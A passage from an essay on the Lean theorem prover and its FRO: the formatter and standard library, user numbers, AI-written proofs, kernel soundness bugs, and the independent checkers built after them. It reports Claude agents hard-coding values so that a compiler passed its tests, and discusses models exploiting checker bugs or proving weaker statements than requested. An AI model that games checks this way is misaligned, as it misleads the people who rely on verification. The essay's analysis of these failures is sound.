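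The formatter appeared in the year 3 roadmap that August. In *Discussion*, a chat thread about the new plan, Rothgang (2025) asked whether further work on Mathlib's own style checks was now a waste of time, and hoped that it was. Marc Huisinga of the FRO replied that the formatter would "hopefully be fully functional by the end of year 3", so the checks were still worth having.

In February 2026, vanhulle offered other users a homemade formatter in a modified copy of Lean (vanhulle 2026, *Built-in Lean formatter*). Patrick Massot, a longtime Lean user, asked whether vanhulle knew that the FRO was "very actively" writing one. Vanhulle remembered seeing it among the FRO's goals but had been unable to find it, and offered to help. Another user then found that each time the homemade version formatted a file, it added four more spaces to any text that ran over several lines. The bug was in existing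 Lean code that vanhulle had reused. Lean also lets users invent their own notation, so a formatter has to handle syntax its developers have never seen. These difficulties make the delay understandable, but the FRO knew about them when it set the deadline.

Other reactions in Rothgang's thread were mixed. Several people were excited about the formatter and Verso. Eric Rodriguez was sad that the FRO had left out a debugger again, and the FRO has since decided not to invest in one for now. Users of the Neovim editor worried because the plan mentioned only VS Code, until Huisinga assured them that the formatter would work in other editors too. Ching-Tsun Chou complained that the manual needed many more examples before anyone could learn from it what Lean's tactics can do. The same problem came up with grind in January 2026, when Bannon, Boisgérault and Morrison (2026) discussed where to read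 about its newest features. Boisgérault wondered whether the best guide was a test file in Lean's source code, and Morrison pointed to the reference manual.

The standard library is unfinished and will probably not become stable as soon as de Moura promised, a promise many users care about more than any single feature. He said in January that 2026 would be the last year of significant changes to the language and standard library, after which changes that break existing code would be rare. But the FRO expects only to bring the basic modules close to stable by February 2027, and it plans to keep changing the more advanced ones quickly.

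### How many people use Lean, and who built what?

In June 2026, the FRO counted more than 250,000 installations of Lean's editor extension, with 143,000 from the VS Code marketplace and 107,000 from Open VSX, an alternative marketplace. It also counted over 9,000 GitHub repositories that depend on Lean. In January, de Moura had reported about 90,000 VS Code installations since the start of 2024, so most of the apparent jump probably comes from including Open VSX. Installations are also a looser measure than the monthly active users in the first roadmap, because they include people who tried Lean only once and may count some people twice if they installed the extension from both marketplaces.

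Lean has also grown by other measures. More than 900 new Lean repositories appeared on GitHub in the last quarter of 2025, 32% more than in the quarter before. Over 50 university courses have used Lean. These figures don't show how much of the growth is due to the FRO, because AI companies were adopting Lean in the same period and drew a lot of attention to it.

People outside the Lean FRO did most of the best-known work in Lean. The history on the FRO's About page lists its own products, such as grind and Verso, alongside the Carleson project, which Floris van Doorn led, and Terence Tao's Equational Theories Project. By June 2026, Mathlib, the community's library, had grown to more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors, well over twice both figures for September 2022. FRO staff help to maintain Mathlib and have greatly reduced the computing resources needed to run it, but mathematicians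 outside the organization wrote most of it.

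## How have AI-written proofs changed its work?

In August 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* calls Claude's proof the first to be computer-checked end to end. By comparison, Mathlib's contributors took nine years to write about 2.5 million lines of Lean. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack balls, at 500,000 lines and 20 years of human labor.

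OpenAI uses Lean in the same way. On 1 August, it published solutions to ten problems, with Lean formalizations. It said that there had been no progress on the main result of each problem for at least a decade, and that each solution had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison accepted the results as reported, but pointed out on his blog that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without success (Willison 2026). On 8 September, OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid, and published a Lean proof.

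Lance Fortnow reported on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on a separate project, had a further Navier–Stokes result but held it back because the Lean verification had not finished. This is better evidence of reliance on Lean than the announcements are, because a company can add a formal proof to a press release for show, whereas Buckmaster was unwilling to publish without one.

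### Proof instead of code review

De Moura wants programmers to work this way too. In February 2026, he argued in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that AI now writes software faster than people can review it. Review was never very reliable. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, went undetected through two years of review and exposed the private communications of millions of people.

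De Moura thinks more testing would not be enough, because an AI can write code that passes the tests without being correct. He cites a C compiler that Claude agents wrote in two weeks, which had values hard-coded to pass its tests. A proof covers every possible input. Proofs used to take too much work for most software, but AI can now write them too, leaving people to specify what the software should do. One shortcut is to write a slow program that is obviously correct and have the AI prove that its fast version gives the same results, as bv_decide does for the two programs that count ones.

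De Moura also thinks the company selling the AI should not control the checker, since it would have a conflict of interest. This is a good argument for an independent Lean FRO.

His claim that "a proof cannot be gamed" is too strong, because an AI can prove a weaker statement than the user wanted. People still have to review the specification, which is usually shorter than the code but not always easier to get right.

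### Testing lean-zip

De Moura's main example was lean-zip, an experiment by Kim Morrison of the FRO. With little human guidance, Claude agents rewrote the C compression library zlib in Lean. Their version passed zlib's existing tests, and they then proved that

decompress(compress(data)) = data

at every compression level, for any data smaller than one gigabyte. The limit was an accident of how the AI built its proof. In the version of the theorem that Lean FRO (2026) presented in June, users set their own maximum size.

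The theorem would also be true of two programs that left the data unchanged, so the evidence that lean-zip behaves like zlib comes partly from the tests. The theorem does not cover files that lean-zip's compressor did not produce, including files made by an attacker.

Kiran Gopinathan, writing as kirancodes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, put lean-zip through a much harsher test in April. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent doing the audit would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent then ran the programs more than 105 million times on generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but found two bugs elsewhere. One was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, which nobody had verified. A file that misstates its size can crash it. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which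 affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.

Some readers objected to the title because Gopinathan had found nothing wrong with the code that Lean had proved correct. They added that the bug was in Lean's runtime, not in the kernel that checks proofs, so it gave no reason to doubt Lean's proofs. Gopinathan agreed that finding no bugs in the verified code was the remarkable result, and compared it to earlier tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler. Those tests found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimizations.

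The objection about the kernel is fair for this bug, but the official kernel runs on the same runtime. In August, the FRO fixed another memory bug in the runtime that an attacker could have used to make the kernel accept a false proof, according to its release notes, *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (Lean FRO, 2026). Lean-zip supports de Moura's claim that AI can write verified software, but users still need to ask which parts nobody has verified.

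### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly apply one rule, which is to halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" written with AI assistance. Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

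The disproof was invalid because it relied on a soundness bug in the kernel. On 28 July, Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, a statement from which every other statement follows, and reported the bug as issue 14576. The FRO had a fix within an hour and released it the same day in *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026).

The bug was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by giving rules for building its members. The type is nested if those rules mention it inside another type, as with a tree whose branches form a list of trees. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, describes the bug as a programming mistake rather than a flaw in Lean's logic. Mathematicians could not have triggered it by accident in ordinary proofs, because Lean catches the error before the proof reaches the kernel. Triggering it required a program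 that sent definitions directly to the kernel.

Nanoda did not have this bug. The old version had an unrelated bug, which Bailey's project had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, and the disproof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the nanoda report. Another external checker, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied its treatment of inductive types.

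AI tools were finding other bugs at the same time. Patrick Hulin had used GPT-5.6 Sol to find one. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) fixed it on 22 July. After the Collatz report, Daniel Selsam, whose IMO Grand Challenge had helped to save Lean at Microsoft, used a cybersecurity AI at OpenAI to search the kernel. He found several more mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them.

Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists five soundness bugs and a possible sixth, including Hulin's and the Collatz bug. Two could get past comparator, the FRO's recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, unless the user also ran an external checker. The 21 August release fixed more. The external checker Nanoda rejected two false proofs that an OpenAI agent had built using one bug, but accepted a false proof based on another, which the FRO believes lean4lean did not have. A careful user would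 therefore have needed at least two up-to-date external checkers.

(In September, the security firm Trail of Bits, in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), showed Lean apparently accepting a nonsense proof, but that bug was in text handling rather than the kernel.)

All this is embarrassing because Lean's selling point is that nobody has to trust whoever wrote a proof. It matters more now that AI systems write so many proofs, because a model rewarded for accepted proofs could learn to look for bugs in Lean instead of valid proofs. This doesn't seem to have happened yet. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

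### Is Lean's kernel too big?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's design invites such bugs. Paulson (2026) argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Lean's kernel assumes too much. Lean builds inductive types into its kernel, while Isabelle derives them and recursive functions from a few basic principles. This is tedious for the developers, but a mistake in the derivation cannot produce a contradiction, because Isabelle's kernel still checks every step.

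Paulson also doubts that Lean should store proof terms for other programs to recheck. Isabelle doesn't need to, because only its kernel can create theorems. He considers stored proof terms a constant burden that doesn't help when the kernel fails. He knew of no case of an independent checker catching a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and nanoda, one such checker, had just failed to catch one.

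The second criticism weakened two days after Paulson's post, when de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the mistakes Selsam had found. Those mistakes came from deliberate searches for bugs, so they do not show that a checker has caught an honest error, but the current worry is malicious proofs. Because proof terms are stored, users can also recheck old proofs with checkers written later.

Paulson's point about size is better supported. Several of the August fixes also concerned inductive types. That summer Breitner built a tool, lean-inductive-models, that constructs every kind of inductive type Lean allows from five basic ones and proves that the construction behaves correctly. Lean's logic is evidently strong enough for the approach Paulson prefers. The tool also caught both of the OpenAI agent's false proofs. The FRO is now renovating the official kernel, and Arthur Adjedj, who is doing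 much of that work, is also writing simpler kernels.

### More checkers, and a verified one

The FRO's first remedy was to make independent checking easier. Comparator takes a trusted theorem statement and an untrusted proof. It confirms that the proof establishes that exact statement from permitted axioms, then has the kernel recheck the proof separately from the code that produced it. Its online version now runs nanoda by default. Anyone can also write a checker and submit it to the FRO's *Lean Kernel Arena*, a public set of tests that includes bad proofs a checker must reject. The Arena had 36 checkers by December.

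A user who had to install and run these tools separately would probably not bother. In its September roadmap, the FRO therefore promised a single command, `lake check`, and it delivered this within weeks. As de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains, the command exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox, which limits what untrusted code can do to the user's computer. With the option `--paranoid`, it also uses four other kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. (De Moura signed that post as a distinguished scientist at AWS, so Amazon does seem to have promoted him.)

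Con-leche is the most ambitious of these. On 30 July, while on leave, Breitner asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory. That version was too slow, but it led to lean-inductive-models and then to con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision.

"Consistent" here means that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they have a model in set theory, an interpretation in terms of sets under which they are all true. False is not true in any model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False. The argument assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a system like Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

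The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, but the apparent circularity would matter only if the proof happened to exploit an undiscovered bug, and other kernels can check it too. A more practical weakness is that the proof does not cover the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and proved with the verification tool Aeneas that the translation follows the same algorithm. To get past both programs, a false proof would now have to exploit similar mistakes in two unrelated compilers or runtimes.

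Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel. When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, people used con-leche to check it.

A project on the general Courtade–Kumar theorem has more than 50 million lines, twenty times as many as Mathlib, and de Moura reports proposals for libraries of over a billion lines. The current method of exporting proofs cannot handle proofs at this scale, so the FRO is working on a more compact format and on checkers that recheck only what has changed.

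### What does "checked in Lean" mean?

Even with a perfect kernel, people would still need to check that the Lean code states the theorem the paper claims. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Xena post by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI published the code alongside the papers without claiming that it proved their main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that some formalizations were unfinished.

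Buzzard thinks readers should first compare the formal statement with the one in the paper. He gives a plausible-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it.

An expert would spot that mistake quickly, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard has not yet met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a wrong list would normally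 make the theorem false. That is reasonable, but the proof would not reveal a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

The reader must also get the code to compile. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He vouched for the proof only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He says he does not know they are true until he has studied them himself. Most mathematicians rely on theorems they have never worked through, though, and with Lean they can at least rerun the check. Friedman is right that rerunning it doesn't help them understand why the theorem is true.

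### Building for AI agents

AI agents are now among Lean's main users, and the FRO plans for them. It wrote in its current six-month roadmap that AI-generated proofs were becoming a major source of grind and bv_decide usage, so the two tactics' error messages and documentation have to work for agents as well as people. The FRO also intends to ship lean-beam, the tool agents use to interact with Lean, as part of Lean because customers have asked for it.

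AI agents may get more out of Lean's manual than people do. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes a weekend in which ten agents built a small programming language and proved 52 theorems about it while de Moura wrote no code. When one agent got stuck, he told it to read the documentation for grind, and that was enough. The agents also copied patterns from Lean's published examples, so the extra examples human users have been asking for would help both groups.

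The Lean FRO gives AI as its reason for not building a debugger, a tool for stepping through a running program to find mistakes. Users keep asking for one, but the FRO argues that agents are already very good at isolating bugs, and that its few compiler engineers should not spend time on something that "matters less every month". This is a sensible bet for people who program with agents, but it leaves everyone else without a debugger.

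The FRO also runs three AI projects. Hex, a set of libraries for computer algebra, is the closest to what de Moura proposed in February. People write its specifications, and agents write the code and the proofs. The FRO says the results already compete with the best unverified software.

In Tau Ceti, a library of AI-written mathematics, mathematicians choose the targets, agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers judge each contribution against published criteria. It already has over 3 million lines, more than Mathlib. It also holds Axiom's definitions of the finite simple groups, so the problem Buzzard describes is partly the FRO's. At present, mostly other AI systems judge whether Tau Ceti's definitions are right.

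Palomar, a public registry of results verified in Lean, should make such problems easier to find. Each entry gives the exact formal statement, the libraries it depends on and the reviewers' comments. Readers of OpenAI's 722 papers could have used a registry like this to look up which main theorems had a Lean proof, instead of waiting for someone like Buzzard to go through the code.
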